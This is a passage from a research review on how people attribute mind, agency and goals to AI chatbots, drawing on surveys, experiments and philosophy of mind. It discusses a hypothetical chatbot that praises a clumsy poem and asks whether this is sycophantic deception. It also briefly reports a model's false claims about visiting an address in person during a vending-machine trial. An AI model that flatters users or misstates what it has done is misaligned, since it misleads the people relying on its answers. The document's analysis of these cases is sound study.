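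The AIMS team tested how much the choice of participants matters. In late 2024 they gave the same questionnaire to their national sample and to 1,510 Americans from Prolific, the recruitment website that the 26-entity study used. The Prolific group was recruited with the site's "Representative Sample" option and was similar in age to the national sample, but it was more liberal, less religious and much more familiar with AI. Sixty-four percent of the Prolific group had had a conversation with a robot or AI.

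The national and Prolific samples differed significantly on 82 percent of the questions. On an index of four mental capacities, the national sample rated existing AI systems at 45.6 out of 100 on average and the Prolific sample rated them at 40.6. People who read and watched more about AI tended to attribute more mind to it, so the Prolific group's greater exposure should have raised its score. Differences in age, politics and the other characteristics the team measured couldn't explain the gap either.

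Much of the research on perceived agency relies on Prolific, so it may slightly underestimate how much mind the general public sees in chatbots. The five-point gap in general ratings of mind is too small to explain why the AIMS ratings for feelings are so much higher than those in the other studies. Nobody knows whether the gap would be similar for power-seeking. But the Prolific group saw less threat from AI, so it might well have given lower ratings for power-seeking too.

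### Four mental capacities from 2021 to 2026

The index in that comparison comes from the main survey waves. It is based on four questions about how far existing AI systems think analytically, are rational, experience emotions and have feelings. None of the questions mentions goals, so the index can show whether people came to attribute more or less mind to AI after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but not whether they became more likely to see it as having goals.

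The 2021 ratings were higher than the team had expected, and they then rose, from an average of about 45.5 across the four questions to about 48.6 in 2023. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, compared 93 results between the two waves and found only nine significant changes after correcting for the number of comparisons. The nine included the rise in mind perception, and the researchers singled out analytic thinking. Anthis and colleagues later reported significant rises on all four questions. On either analysis, an average rise of three points is small for a period in which chatbots went from a specialist subject to front-page news.

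By late 2024 the average had fallen back to 45.6, almost exactly the 2021 figure. Pauketat and colleagues compare answers to individual questions from that wave with those from 2021 and 2023. If the ratings for analytic thinking and rationality had stayed at their 2023 level, those for emotions and feelings would have had to drop below their 2021 level to bring the average down that far. From the average alone, it seems more likely that most of the four ratings fell slightly.

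Sentience Institute reports that in November 2026, ratings of AI's emotions and feelings were back at their 2021 levels, even though far more people were using AI. The text of the announcement gives no result for analytic thinking or rationality, so the fall is evidence that people attribute less experience to AI than in 2023, but not that they attribute less agency to it. The share of Americans who think that some current AIs are sentient barely changed, from 18 percent in 2021 to 17 percent in 2026.

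Worry about AI rose between 2021 and 2023, and in 2026 Americans were still significantly more worried than in 2021 about harm to themselves, to other people in the country and to future people. Ratings for emotions and feelings were no higher in 2026 than in 2021, so a growing belief that AI has feelings can't explain the extra worry.

A growing belief that AI has goals of its own might explain the trend, but so might fear of what companies, criminals or governments will do with AI. People can expect AI to cause harm without thinking it intends to. The finding that 85 percent want AI to be subservient to humans is also hard to interpret, because people could want this whether they see AI as a rebellious machine or an ordinary tool. Experiments that describe an AI as autonomous or sentient can separate these possibilities better than a trend can.

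### Newer questions about AI's mental faculties

The ratings of goals, motivations and power-seeking date from 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, and people may answer differently now. Sentience Institute ran another supplement in 2025, on reactions to AI mental faculties. Pauketat's (2026) *2025 End of Year Summary* and the announcement of the 2026 wave both mention it but give no results. The 2023 means are best treated as a baseline until newer figures on the same questions are available.

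In a recent survey, Dreksler and colleagues approached the subject indirectly by asking which tasks an AI would need subjective experience to do as well as a skilled human. Only 20 percent of the public thought it would need subjective experience to accumulate vast wealth, compared with 33 percent for running a political campaign and 68 percent for serving as a therapist. Most people can evidently imagine a machine doing the first two without feeling anything, which fits the higher AIMS ratings for seeking power than for having feelings. But the question was about what an AI could achieve rather than whether it would have goals of its own, and a machine could accumulate wealth because its owner told it to.

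In the same survey, however, 59 percent agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it, and 14 percent disagreed. Those who agreed may have supposed that a system able to feel would also want things for itself, but Dreksler and colleagues did not ask for reasons. They list agency and autonomy among the perceptions that researchers still need to study.

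*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes questions about loss of human control and about who is responsible when AI causes harm: the user, the developer or deployer, or the AI system itself. A respondent who chooses the system may think it acted on a motive of its own, or only that it malfunctioned. A survey could distinguish these views by asking whether the system was trying to cause the harm.

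## How ratings change after people see a chatbot's answers

The AIMS surveys questioned different people each time, and many of them had never talked to a chatbot. In a series of experiments, the psychologists Oliver Jacobs, Farid Pazhoohi and Alan Kingstone instead questioned the same people before and after they saw a chatbot's answers, to find out how the answers affected their opinion of it. Ratings tended to rise afterwards, most consistently for agency, though this does not necessarily mean people became more likely to think a chatbot has goals.

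### Three prompts with ChatGPT's replies

The first experiment, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone's *Brief exposure increases mind perception to ChatGPT*, appeared as a preprint in March 2023. Participants rated ChatGPT's agency and experience, read three short prompts with its replies, and then rated it again. According to *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), the 26-entity study, participants rated ChatGPT higher on agency than on experience, and both ratings rose after they read the replies. How much the ratings rose depended on a person's general tendency to see human qualities in nonhuman things.

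ChatGPT had been out for only about four months at the time. *Perceptions of artificial intelligence system's aptitude to judge morality and competence* reports studies from the same months, in which 30 percent of participants in January 2023 said they had come across such chatbots, compared with 73 percent of a different group in April. The three replies may have been the first that some of Jacobs's participants had read from a chatbot. The same replies would probably change fewer opinions today, because more people have already seen what a chatbot can do.

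### Four experiments with ChatGPT, LLaMA and Claude

*Attributing Mind to Large Language Models* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone), a journal article published in January 2026, reports four experiments with ChatGPT, Meta's LLaMA and Anthropic's Claude. Some participants read examples of a chatbot's replies, while others chatted with it themselves. Even a brief demonstration raised ratings of agency, but ratings of experience rose only in some cases. Pazhoohi summarised the experiments for the magazine *Psychology Today* in *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (2026).

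Reading examples sometimes raised the ratings more than chatting did. Pazhoohi thinks this is because many of the people who chatted asked factual questions, as they would with a search engine, and got factual answers, while the prepared examples could show humour, creativity and unusual reasoning. If so, experiments with hand-picked replies may overestimate how much an ordinary first conversation changes people's minds. Banks and Li's participants rated agency slightly lower after chatting than before, although they rated AI in general the first time and one AI companion the second.

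Pazhoohi's summary supports the claim that agency ratings rise more consistently than experience ratings. It doesn't show that agency ratings rise by a larger amount, because it gives no figures for the size of the changes.

How the changes in agency and experience ratings compare can also depend on how researchers measure them. In one experiment in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, 101 people rated an AI after the experimenters had led about half of them to see a mind in it. That group's mean rating was 0.74 points higher than the other group's for agency (3.50 against 2.76) and 0.98 points higher for experience (2.21 against 1.23). Dividing each difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's ratings vary, gives Cohen's d, which was 0.49 for agency and 0.90 for experience. The gap between agency and experience is wider on this measure because nearly everyone in the comparison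 group rated experience close to the bottom of the scale, which made the standard deviation small. The experiment tried to change how people saw the AI instead of just showing them its replies, but it shows that experience ratings are not fixed at the bottom.

People can rate a chatbot higher on agency without seeing a goal behind its replies. A clever reply is good evidence that a chatbot can do something like thinking, weaker evidence that it can plan, and hardly any evidence that it wants something from the reader.

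### Whether the questionnaire causes the rise

People may change their answers just because they are answering a second time. They may have thought about the question in the meantime, or may use the scale differently once they know what is on it. Participants who rate a chatbot, read some impressive replies and then see the same questions again can also easily guess that the researchers expect higher ratings, and some will give higher ratings for that reason. A control group that read something unrelated between the two ratings would show how much ratings rise through repetition, but not how much they rise through this guessing, because the control group would have no reason to think the researchers expected higher ratings.

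Ratings changed differently after reading than after chatting, which is some evidence that the replies matter. Repetition alone should have raised ratings about equally in both cases. It is harder to rule out that participants guessed the experiment's purpose, since hand-picked examples may make it more obvious than a chat about facts does.

Researchers can avoid repetition by having each person answer only once and comparing groups. Chen and colleagues did this in their experiment with 470 Americans, which they also report in *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*. The 118 people who saw no video rated language models 2.89 out of 7 on average across all 40 capacities. The average was 2.80 among those who watched a video presenting the models as machines and 2.90 among those who watched one presenting them as tools. Thinking about language models for a few minutes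 is evidently not enough to raise ratings. In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) also found that whether a news story described language models in human-like or computational terms had no effect on the minds that 529 people ascribed to them.

The best evidence that a chatbot's replies can change people's ratings comes from two randomised trials with British adults. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) changed a language model's style using a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that can be added to or subtracted from the model's internal calculations. Adding it made the model warm, sociable and inclined to claim feelings and experiences of its own, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. In the longer trial, 2,028 people were randomly assigned to one of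 five versions and talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Everyone answered the same questions on the same schedule, so answering them repeatedly cannot explain a difference between the versions.

After the four weeks, people who had talked to the warm versions rated how conscious AI seemed 11 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people who had talked to the cold ones. They also scored 4.9 points higher on the belief that AI really is conscious and has feelings, although most participants still thought it has neither consciousness nor feelings.

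In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the final questions a month later. The warm versions made no detectable difference to their belief that AI is really conscious (0.9 points). Kirk and colleagues conclude that people need repeated conversations before they generalise from one chatbot to AI systems as a whole. But a single conversation may have had an effect that wore off within the month, which would explain why Jacobs and colleagues, who asked people immediately, found changes after a few replies.

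The trials compared warm chatbots with cold ones, and their questions were about consciousness and feelings, so they don't show that using a chatbot makes people more likely to think it can plan. But they suggest why ratings of experience rose only sometimes in the experiments by Jacobs and colleagues. Readers have little reason to think that a chatbot feels anything if it solves a problem without claiming to have feelings.

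Another possibility is that people credit any regular conversation partner with more of a mind as they get to know it. *The AI Tipping Point* (Zaman and Hale, 2026) proposes testing this with a study in which participants debate civic issues over several sessions with either an AI agent or a trained human. The researchers would also vary whether the AI remembers earlier sessions and how agreeable it is. Comparing the AI with the human partners would help separate the effects of those features from the effects of the debates.

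### Ratings of one's own mind

Reading a chatbot's replies also changes how people rate themselves. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) asked participants to rate their own agency and experience, and how uniquely human each was, before and after reading a language model's replies. According to a summary of the same title by pilyoung, a developmental psychologist, 133 people with an average age of 40 took part online and read examples of ChatGPT answering difficult questions. Afterwards, they rated their own agency and experience higher but thought both were less uniquely human.

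The rise in self-ratings is odd, because the participants had learned nothing new about themselves. According to pilyoung, it may be a protective reaction, in which people who compare themselves directly with ChatGPT play down its abilities. But people may also give higher ratings the second time, whatever they are rating, which might explain some of the rise in ChatGPT's ratings too. The fall in the uniqueness ratings is evidence against this. If ChatGPT's answers made agency seem less unique to humans, people had probably started to see more of it in ChatGPT.

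The participants also came to see experience as less uniquely human, even though answering a difficult question requires no feelings. They may have taken the replies as a sign of a mind in general, much as Tzelios and colleagues would predict if people judge minds along a single dimension.

Xu and colleagues (2025) found a related change in three experiments with 920 people, published in *BMC Psychology*. People who saw robots as having a lot of agency rated agency as less essential to being human. The researchers argue that machines that can plan and act threaten people's sense of being distinctive, which people can preserve by deciding that something else makes them human. Jacobs and colleagues measured a different judgment, since someone can accept that planning is no longer uniquely human and still think that a person who could not plan would lack something essential.

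### What the replies contain

Chen and colleagues suggest that what people already know about something and how complex its behaviour is both influence whether they attribute a mind to it. People will describe even simple shapes moving around a screen as pursuing goals, although they know the shapes are not alive. The experiment with the videos tested neither influence, but other researchers have examined which features of a reply affect these judgements.

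For *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025) took 99 passages from conversations with Claude 3 Opus. Three researchers scored each passage on eight features, including fluency, logical reasoning, empathy and knowledge. Then 123 South Koreans, who knew that an AI had written the passages, rated how conscious it seemed in each. The team ran a separate regression for each participant to see which features went with higher ratings.

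The features predicted the ratings of 82 people. The chatbot tended to seem more conscious in passages where it reflected on itself or expressed emotions. Self-reflection was a significant predictor for 39 people and emotion for 35. Knowledge was also significant for 39 people, but it mainly lowered the ratings. No feature was significant for even half of the participants, and fluent language made the chatbot seem more conscious to some and less so to others. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) similarly found that a model's warmth and its grasp of what the user was thinking predicted how human-like it seemed. Its competence predicted how much people trusted it, but not how human-like it seemed.

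These findings are about how conscious and human-like a chatbot seems, and quite different features may make it seem more like an agent. For example, a knowledgeable reply that makes a chatbot seem less conscious could well make it seem more capable of thinking. Neither result shows what makes people suspect that a chatbot has a motive.

An experiment with robots comes closer to that. In *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) asked 664 Americans to imagine that they were looking for a parking space and a man or one of five robots pointed out a free one. In half the versions, the man or robot also offered them $10 to park there. The researchers expected the unexplained money to make people suspect "phantom costs", meaning hidden motives or risks that would account for the generous offer.

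Participants were more suspicious when the offer of a parking space came with money. On a seven-point scale of suspicion, which covered both hidden reasons for the offer and problems with the space, the average was 3.10 without the money and 4.55 with it. When participants explained a robot's offer in their own words, they were also more likely to mention its intentions, desires or beliefs if the robot had offered money, and less likely to mention its programming or a malfunction.

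But the offer of money lowered ratings of "intentionality" from 4.44 to 4.14. That scale combined ratings of how intentional, rational, intelligent and self-reliant the robot or man seemed, and paying someone to take a free parking space does not seem very rational. Participants who gave higher intentionality ratings were also less suspicious on average. A score for something close to agency therefore fell while people became more inclined to look for a motive. If chatbots have the same effect, a researcher who recorded only agency ratings before and after a suspicious reply could miss the suspicion.

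### What people already know

One might expect people to see less of a mind in chatbots after learning more about how chatbots work. Chen and colleagues point out that young children, who have less experience of the world, often misjudge what others believe or intend, and that people with limited knowledge are more likely to attribute mental lives to objects.

For chatbots, most of the evidence shows the opposite. In a study by Kang and colleagues, participants who reported a better understanding of the training, operation and use of language models thought it more likely that Claude 3 Opus was conscious (a correlation of 0.34), as did those who used chatbots more often (0.31). Pazhoohi reports that people with more previous exposure to chatbots attributed more mind to them, and the AIMS team found the same for people who read and watched more about AI.

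These correlations are moderate and could have several causes. Using chatbots may persuade people that chatbots have minds, or people who already suspect this may be keener to use chatbots and read about them. Most people's knowledge of chatbots comes from using them or following the news, which is different from knowing how a model produces the next word. Kang's team added up answers about both kinds of knowledge, so the total cannot show whether technical understanding alone would lower the ratings.

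People's circumstances also matter, and may affect ratings of experience and agency differently. In *Artificial minds and real beliefs* (2025), Jacobs found that lonelier people attributed more experience to language models, but not more agency. The size of the effect on experience depended on how much people had used the models before. Loneliness may lead people to hope that a chatbot can feel, but there is less reason for loneliness to affect whether they think a chatbot can plan.

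## Explaining a language model by its reasons or by its mechanism

A person who rates a chatbot low on having intentions may say a minute later that it "wanted" to change the subject. People's explanations of particular answers are therefore worth studying separately from their ratings.

People may explain an answer by the chatbot's reasons, taking Dennett's intentional stance, or by its mechanism. Much of the research on which kind of explanation people prefer is about robots.

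### Two sentences about a robot

Marchesi and colleagues (2019) introduced the InStance test in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* Each of its 34 items shows three pictures that tell a short story about iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. Participants move a slider between a mechanistic and a mental description of what happened. In one item, the mechanistic description is that iCub grasped the closest object, and the mental description is that iCub was fascinated by tool use. Scores range from 0 (completely mechanistic) to 100 (completely mental). The average was about 41, so people leaned slightly toward the mechanistic descriptions.

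The slider treats the two descriptions as alternatives, although a robot could both grasp the closest object and be fascinated by tools. Someone who accepts both descriptions would have to put the slider near the middle, as would someone who is unsure. The wording of the mental descriptions also matters. Fascination is a feeling, so a participant who thinks iCub feels nothing may reject that sentence but still readily say that iCub was trying to pick up a tool.

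iCub has a face and hands, which may encourage people to see a mind in it. Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues (2026), in *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots*, chose a small wheeled robot to reduce this influence. Their robot drives around a simulated bookshop or house, and a language model writes its side of a conversation with the user in one of three styles. The robot's remarks can be about its beliefs and intentions, about goals and purposes, or about low-level operations. Viewers can watch the same journey with any of these commentaries or with none. Comparing their answers would show how much of the mind they see in the robot comes from its words and how much from its movements.

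In a sample scene, the user sends the robot to the wellness shelf. In the first style, the robot replies that it believes it knows where it is going, but also that its navigation system is engaged. When the user asks about its state, it gives the shelf's coordinates. Viewers of this version would hear a lot about mechanism as well as beliefs. Pisaneschi and colleagues offer the platform as a foundation for later experiments, which may need commentaries that differ more clearly from each other.

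A chatbot's behaviour is harder to keep fixed while changing the explanation, because the behaviour consists of text and any explanation the chatbot gives of its own answer adds to it. Researchers can avoid this problem by having someone else describe the system.

### Machines, tools and companions

Chen and colleagues did this in an experiment with 470 Americans, most of whom watched one of three videos about language models before rating the models on 40 capacities. The videos were each less than five minutes long and had the same narrator, nearly the same introduction and conclusion, and a similar passage about learning from large amounts of text. Each also had one section that the others didn't.

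Chen and colleagues based three videos about language models on Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances. The machine video explained how a model predicts the next word. The narrator gave the example of a sentence that begins "My favorite summer activity is going to the". The model assigns a probability to every word it could add, then picks one of the most likely, such as "beach". The tool video covered what people use language models for and how to phrase a request. In the companion video, the narrator compared talking to a language model to talking to a close friend who truly cares about you, and ended by calling such models "social and intelligent beings". This video showed the model as a robot, while the other two showed it as a labeled box.

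People who saw the companion video gave higher ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, than the other three groups combined:

| Capacities | Companion video | Machine video, tool video or no video |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, including having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The averages for all 40 capacities weight the cognitive, emotional and physiological groups equally. *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, the team's earlier report of the same experiment, grouped the capacities into body, heart and mind instead. That produced higher averages, including 3.37 for the companion video, but the conclusion was the same.

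Some participants may have repeated what they had heard. The instructions told people who had watched a video to base their ratings on their previous experience and what they had just learned from the video. If a narrator has just called language models social and intelligent beings, a cooperative participant will rate them higher without necessarily being persuaded. Chen and colleagues partly addressed this by leaving out the five capacities the companion video mentioned. The difference remained, so participants must have drawn some conclusions of their own.

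The same instructions make it more surprising that the machine video did not lower the ratings. Its viewers had just learned that a language model produces text by predicting one word after another, and the researchers had asked them to use what they learned, yet they rated the models about as high as people who saw no video. The emotional and physiological ratings had little room to fall, but the cognitive ratings were above the middle of the scale and could easily have dropped.

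The video may have changed little because the participants already thought of language models as machines. Another possible reason is that it described the mechanism partly in mental terms. The narrator said that a component called attention helps the model "pay attention" to clues, and called the first stage of prediction "context understanding". Paying attention was one of the 40 capacities that participants then rated. Or people may see no conflict between the two kinds of description, and think that a system can reason by predicting words.

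The ratings for intentions are the most relevant to whether people think a chatbot has goals, but Chen and colleagues show them only on a graph. Among people who had seen no video, intentions rated highest of the 15 capacities that the earlier report placed under the body, ahead of thoughts and free will. This is weak evidence that people think chatbots have intentions, because the 15 also included hunger and tiredness. The team used five capacities again in a second experiment (intentions, free will, thoughts, beliefs and self-awareness), and their combined average is a better indication. It was 2.14 in the first experiment and 2.19 in the second, or about 20 on a scale from 0 to 100, which is half the AIMS figure for the intentions of the average AI.

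The companion video raised the average for the emotional group by about half a point, and the rating for intentions probably rose with it. The video presented the language model as a friend who wants to understand and support the user, so it gave people no reason to think that a model's intentions might conflict with theirs. Chen and colleagues did not test an unfriendly intentional explanation, such as that a chatbot recommends a product because it wants the user's money. Although people who had watched the companion video saw more of a mind in the models, they trusted the models' output less than people who had watched the tool video (4.31 against 4.77).

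### Answers that contradict themselves

The second experiment, in August 2025, tested whether the videos affected how people used a chatbot's answers. Chen and colleagues gave 604 new participants eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers and a response from a fictitious language model called Theta. Half of the responses were correct. Half contradicted themselves, and these were as likely to be correct as the others. One of them contained the claim that it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then the claim that the Jamaican government had completely banned diving there, and then a description of the tours that companies offer.

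Participants chose the same answer as Theta 75 percent of the time. The video they had seen made no clear difference, with group averages between 74 and 77 percent. Agreement fell from 85 percent when Theta's response was consistent to 62 percent when it contained a contradiction. The drop was larger among participants who had watched the machine video, from 87 to 57 percent.

The videos may have led people to expect different kinds of mistake. A friend who knows the answer doesn't usually say that diving is both banned and available. Someone who has just learned that a program picks each word from a list of likely ones has a reason to expect fluent but inconsistent text. This is a guess, since nobody asked participants to explain Theta's contradictions. Their caution also didn't help them on this test. The contradictory responses were correct as often as the consistent ones, so participants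 got about 45 percent of the questions right in either case.

The companion video's effect on the ratings appeared again nine months after the first experiment, but it was weaker among people who had answered the questions before rating the models. Among people who had watched the video, those who then read Theta's responses rated language models 5.41 for cognitive capacities, compared with 5.83 for those who had not yet read them. Ratings for emotional capacities, which included having intentions, did not clearly change. In the experiments by Jacobs and colleagues, reading a chatbot's replies tended to raise agency ratings, but those replies showed the chatbot at its best, whereas half of Theta's contradicted themselves.

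### A flattering answer explained both ways

The videos were about language models in general, but the two kinds of explanation are easier to compare when they apply to a single answer. Suppose a man asks a chatbot what it thinks of a poem he wrote. Most readers would find the poem clumsy, but the chatbot calls it moving and original.

Someone might explain the answer by the chatbot's reasons, saying that it could tell he was hoping for praise and wanted to please him. Someone else might explain it by the mechanism, saying that the developers trained the model partly on people's ratings of its answers, and that because people tend to rate praise for their own work highly, the training made praise a more likely reply to a message like his.

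Both explanations lead us to expect the chatbot to praise his next poem too. But suppose he sends the first poem again in a new conversation, says that a stranger wrote it, and the chatbot calls it clumsy. If we explain the chatbot by its reasons, it seems to have known the poem was weak when it praised it, and to have hidden this from him. On the mechanistic explanation, he has found that the words "I wrote this" make praise more likely.

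The praise is strategic deception only under the first explanation. Under the second, the man is just as wrong about his poem, but the chatbot did not set out to mislead him. People can therefore agree on everything the chatbot wrote and still disagree about whether it deceived him.

Further conversations might help decide between the explanations. The man could say that he is entering a competition tomorrow and will be grateful for every fault the chatbot can find. If it wants to please him and understands the request, it should now criticise the poem, whereas a tendency to praise that comes from training might persist. He could also change something that is no reason to like the poem more or less, such as the wording of his greeting. If the verdict changes with the greeting, that supports the mechanistic explanation.

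Neither test would force a determined person to give up their explanation. If the praise continued, someone who explains the chatbot by its reasons could say that it wanted to spare the man's feelings. If the praise stopped, someone who explains it by its mechanism could say that the developers had also trained the model to follow instructions. A mechanistic explanation as loose as "the training made it likely" can fit almost any answer, and so can an explanation by reasons if people can choose a new motive each time.

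### What people mean when they say that it wanted to

The man might tell a friend that the chatbot "was only trying to be nice" and then, if asked, deny that it has a mind. The remark may be a figure of speech, like saying that a car doesn't want to start on a cold morning. He may also be predicting what the chatbot will do by supposing that it tries to be nice, without caring whether that is true, much as people do with a chess computer.

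Or he may believe it, in which case his denial would be less of a contradiction than it seems, because many people probably take "having a mind" to mean having feelings or being conscious. The AIMS participants, for instance, gave language models higher ratings for motivations than for feelings. Someone could sincerely think that a chatbot tries to please users but has no feelings or consciousness.

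In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, the philosopher Henry Shevlin (2026) calls an attribution of a mental state "ironic" if the speaker does not mean it literally, as when readers discuss what a character in a novel wants. An attribution is unironic if the speaker would sincerely stand by it on reflection. Shevlin adds that the boundary is often unclear, since many users of companion chatbots are half-playful and may not know how seriously they mean what they say.

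Asking people whether they literally mean that a chatbot was trying to do something may not reveal what they believed, because they may be embarrassed to say yes or may form an opinion only when asked. A more careful test could be to offer a paraphrase. If someone accepts "it tends to produce praise" in place of "it was trying to be nice", they were probably using a figure of speech. If they feel the paraphrase leaves something out, the researcher can ask what.

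A researcher could test whether he uses the chatbot's wish to be nice to predict its behavior by describing situations where the two explanations lead to different expectations, such as the request for criticism before a competition, and asking him what the chatbot will do. If he relies on the wish for prediction, he would base his forecast on it, which he would have no reason to do if it were only a figure of speech. But he should stop relying on it once another method predicts better.

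Predictions alone cannot show that a person believes in the motive, because people also make good predictions from assumptions they know to be false. Other reactions may be better evidence of belief. The man might resent the chatbot for flattering him, feel that it owes him an apology, or keep thinking that it wanted to please him even when the idea is no longer useful. He might even make sacrifices because of what he believes. Shevlin gives the example of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who announced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious and looked for a lawyer to represent it. Google dismissed him. Someone who takes such risks is unlikely to be speaking ironically.

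Resentment is weaker evidence, since people also swear at printers. Brain scans are also inconclusive. Pisaneschi and colleagues report that in brain-imaging studies of rock, paper, scissors, merely believing that a computer opponent is rational activated the network people use to think about minds. Players might use that network because they believe the opponent wants to win, or because pretending that it does helps them guess its next move.

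Some people clearly mean what they say literally, at least about consciousness. Shevlin cites a 2025 survey by the Collective Intelligence Project of more than 3,000 people in 70 countries, in which about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was sentient or conscious. The figure includes anyone who believed this even briefly, and the question was not about goals. A similar question about motives, with a follow-up on whether people meant their answer literally, would give a much better idea of how many users think a chatbot is pursuing goals.

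### Whether a complete mechanism leaves room for reasons

A separate dispute concerns whether people are right to explain a language model by its reasons. Shevlin sets out three positions on this and leaves aside whether language models are conscious.

The first view is that language models are mindless machines and that it is a mistake to attribute beliefs or desires to them. A common argument is that we already know a model predicts the next word through a very large calculation, so there is nothing left for beliefs to explain. Shevlin quotes the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who calls a language model "just a statistical algorithm" that does not think.

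Shevlin replies that almost any complex system can be described at several levels. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished a process's purpose, the procedure that achieves it, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. When people sense temperature, for instance, the purpose is to detect when it is too hot or too cold. The procedure compares signals from warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive sensors, and nerves in the skin, spinal cord and brain carry it out. All three descriptions can be true at once. A full account of a person's neurons would not show that the person has no beliefs, so an account of word prediction cannot by itself show that a language model has none.

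This reply seems right, but it only removes an objection. A thermostat can also be described at several levels, and that is no reason to think it has opinions. The reply does suggest that participants whose cognitive ratings stayed the same after the machine video were not necessarily confused.

How a system works still matters for some mental states. People with aphantasia report having no mental images, yet they can do tasks that other people do by rotating an image in their heads. We say they do these tasks without imagery, rather than with an unusual kind of imagery, so having mental imagery evidently depends on how a person does the task. Shevlin calls such states "deep" and includes pain and nausea among them. Beliefs and desires are relatively "shallow", because we usually attribute them from stable behaviour. If a colleague buys a lottery ticket every week, we say she wants to win,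 even if we know nothing about her brain.

Shevlin therefore thinks that beliefs, desires and intentions are the mental states we could most plausibly attribute to a language model. Chen and colleagues' participants, however, were far more willing to say that a language model knows things than that it holds beliefs. It is odd to say that a system knows Paris is in France but has no beliefs about where Paris is. Participants may have used "knowing" in the loose sense in which an encyclopedia contains knowledge, and taken "belief" to mean a personal conviction. If so, the public and the philosophers disagree more about what the words mean than about language models.

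### The argument from successful prediction

The best argument for explaining language models by reasons is that it works. People can predict ChatGPT's response to a question well by imagining what a helpful and honest assistant would say. No user could realistically calculate the response from the model's internal numbers. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that explaining people by their beliefs and desires works so well because beliefs and desires really exist. One could make the same argument about language models.

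However, the success may have another explanation. Language models learn from text by people who have beliefs and desires, so a system that continues such text well will produce sentences that someone with beliefs and desires might write. This matters most when chatbots talk about themselves. People often write about their inner states, so we should expect a language model to produce similar remarks whether or not it has inner states.

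Some of these remarks are plainly false. When the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine business in its offices, the model claimed to have visited an address in person and said it would deliver goods wearing "a blue blazer and a red tie". Someone who took this as a sincere statement of intention would have predicted the delivery wrongly.

The second position, which Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023, is that people should treat what a language model says as role-play. Users can ask what the character wants, as they would with a character in a play, and use the answer to predict what the model will say without believing that the character exists. Shanahan and colleagues are cautious about whether anything in the model has mental states, but a stricter version of the position would deny that anything does.

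The first of Shevlin's two objections to the strict version is practical. Companion chatbots use the first person, emotional language and relationship-building techniques, which make it hard for users to keep the distance that a theatregoer has from Hamlet. This is a good reason to doubt that ordinary users will stick to the role-play view, but it is not evidence against the view.

The second objection is that role-play normally requires an actor. A character on stage seems angry because a real person intends to portray anger. If nothing in a language model has intentions, it is unclear who is playing the part. One could compare the model to the Surrealist game "exquisite corpse", in which each player adds words or a drawing after seeing only a fragment of what came before. The result can make sense even though nobody planned it. Shevlin thinks this comparison fits early language models,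 which drifted from one voice to another, better than current assistants, which keep a stable character while they search the web, respond to new information and work with other systems.

That stability does not have to come from an actor. The developers trained the model to behave consistently, and the training may have produced a reliable disposition without any intention to play a part. The disagreement is then about whether such a reliable and flexible disposition already amounts to wanting something.

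### When a disposition counts as a belief

The third position is that language models are minimal cognitive agents, with something like beliefs and desires but perhaps little else. Dennett's theory supports this view. He held that a system has beliefs if treating it as a believer captures real patterns in its behaviour that we would otherwise miss. Successful prediction is therefore a large part of what having beliefs means on his theory, and not just evidence of them.

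Under Fodor's stricter theory, a believer must have structured internal representations whose parts it can recombine into an unlimited number of thoughts, so a system could behave exactly as if it had beliefs and still have none. Other philosophers add requirements drawn from human psychology. For example, evidence against a belief must make the believer feel bad, which is unlikely to happen in a language model.

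Critics of Dennett's generous standard point out that by that standard chess computers have beliefs too. Shevlin replies that a chess computer's "beliefs" are only about the game, while a language model has belief-like states about almost everything people can put into words and can combine them to reach new conclusions. He suggests treating belief as varying by degree along several dimensions, such as how much a state responds to evidence and how much it affects other conclusions. Human beliefs also vary in these ways. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a relative, but they often don't reason from this belief as one would expect, for example by wondering where the real relative has gone.

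A graded view makes it easier to describe language models without deciding whether they are "true believers", but it also makes flattering answers harder to judge. If a chatbot only half believes that a poem is clumsy and praises it, it is unclear whether the chatbot is lying.

Critics of intentional explanations worry mainly about systematic mistakes. People misread strangers' moods in different ways on different days, but if developers design chatbots to seem like people, users will consistently attribute too much mind to them. Users' impressions would then be poor evidence of what the system is like, because the design would produce them whether or not the system had a mind. In *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models*, Ferrario, Termine and Facchini describe social and ethical risks that arise when people attribute parts of a social identity, such as social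 roles, to conversational systems. If the man with the poem thinks of the chatbot as a critic or a friend, he may give its praise more weight than it deserves.

This criticism is strongest for feelings and friendship, which the companion video described and which Shevlin also thinks chatbots should not claim. It is weaker for a modest explanation such as "it tends to tell people what they want to hear", which gives the user a reason to be wary of the praise and can be checked against what the chatbot does. A user can also make the opposite mistake, and be so certain that a program cannot have goals that they fail to notice its answers consistently push toward the same result.

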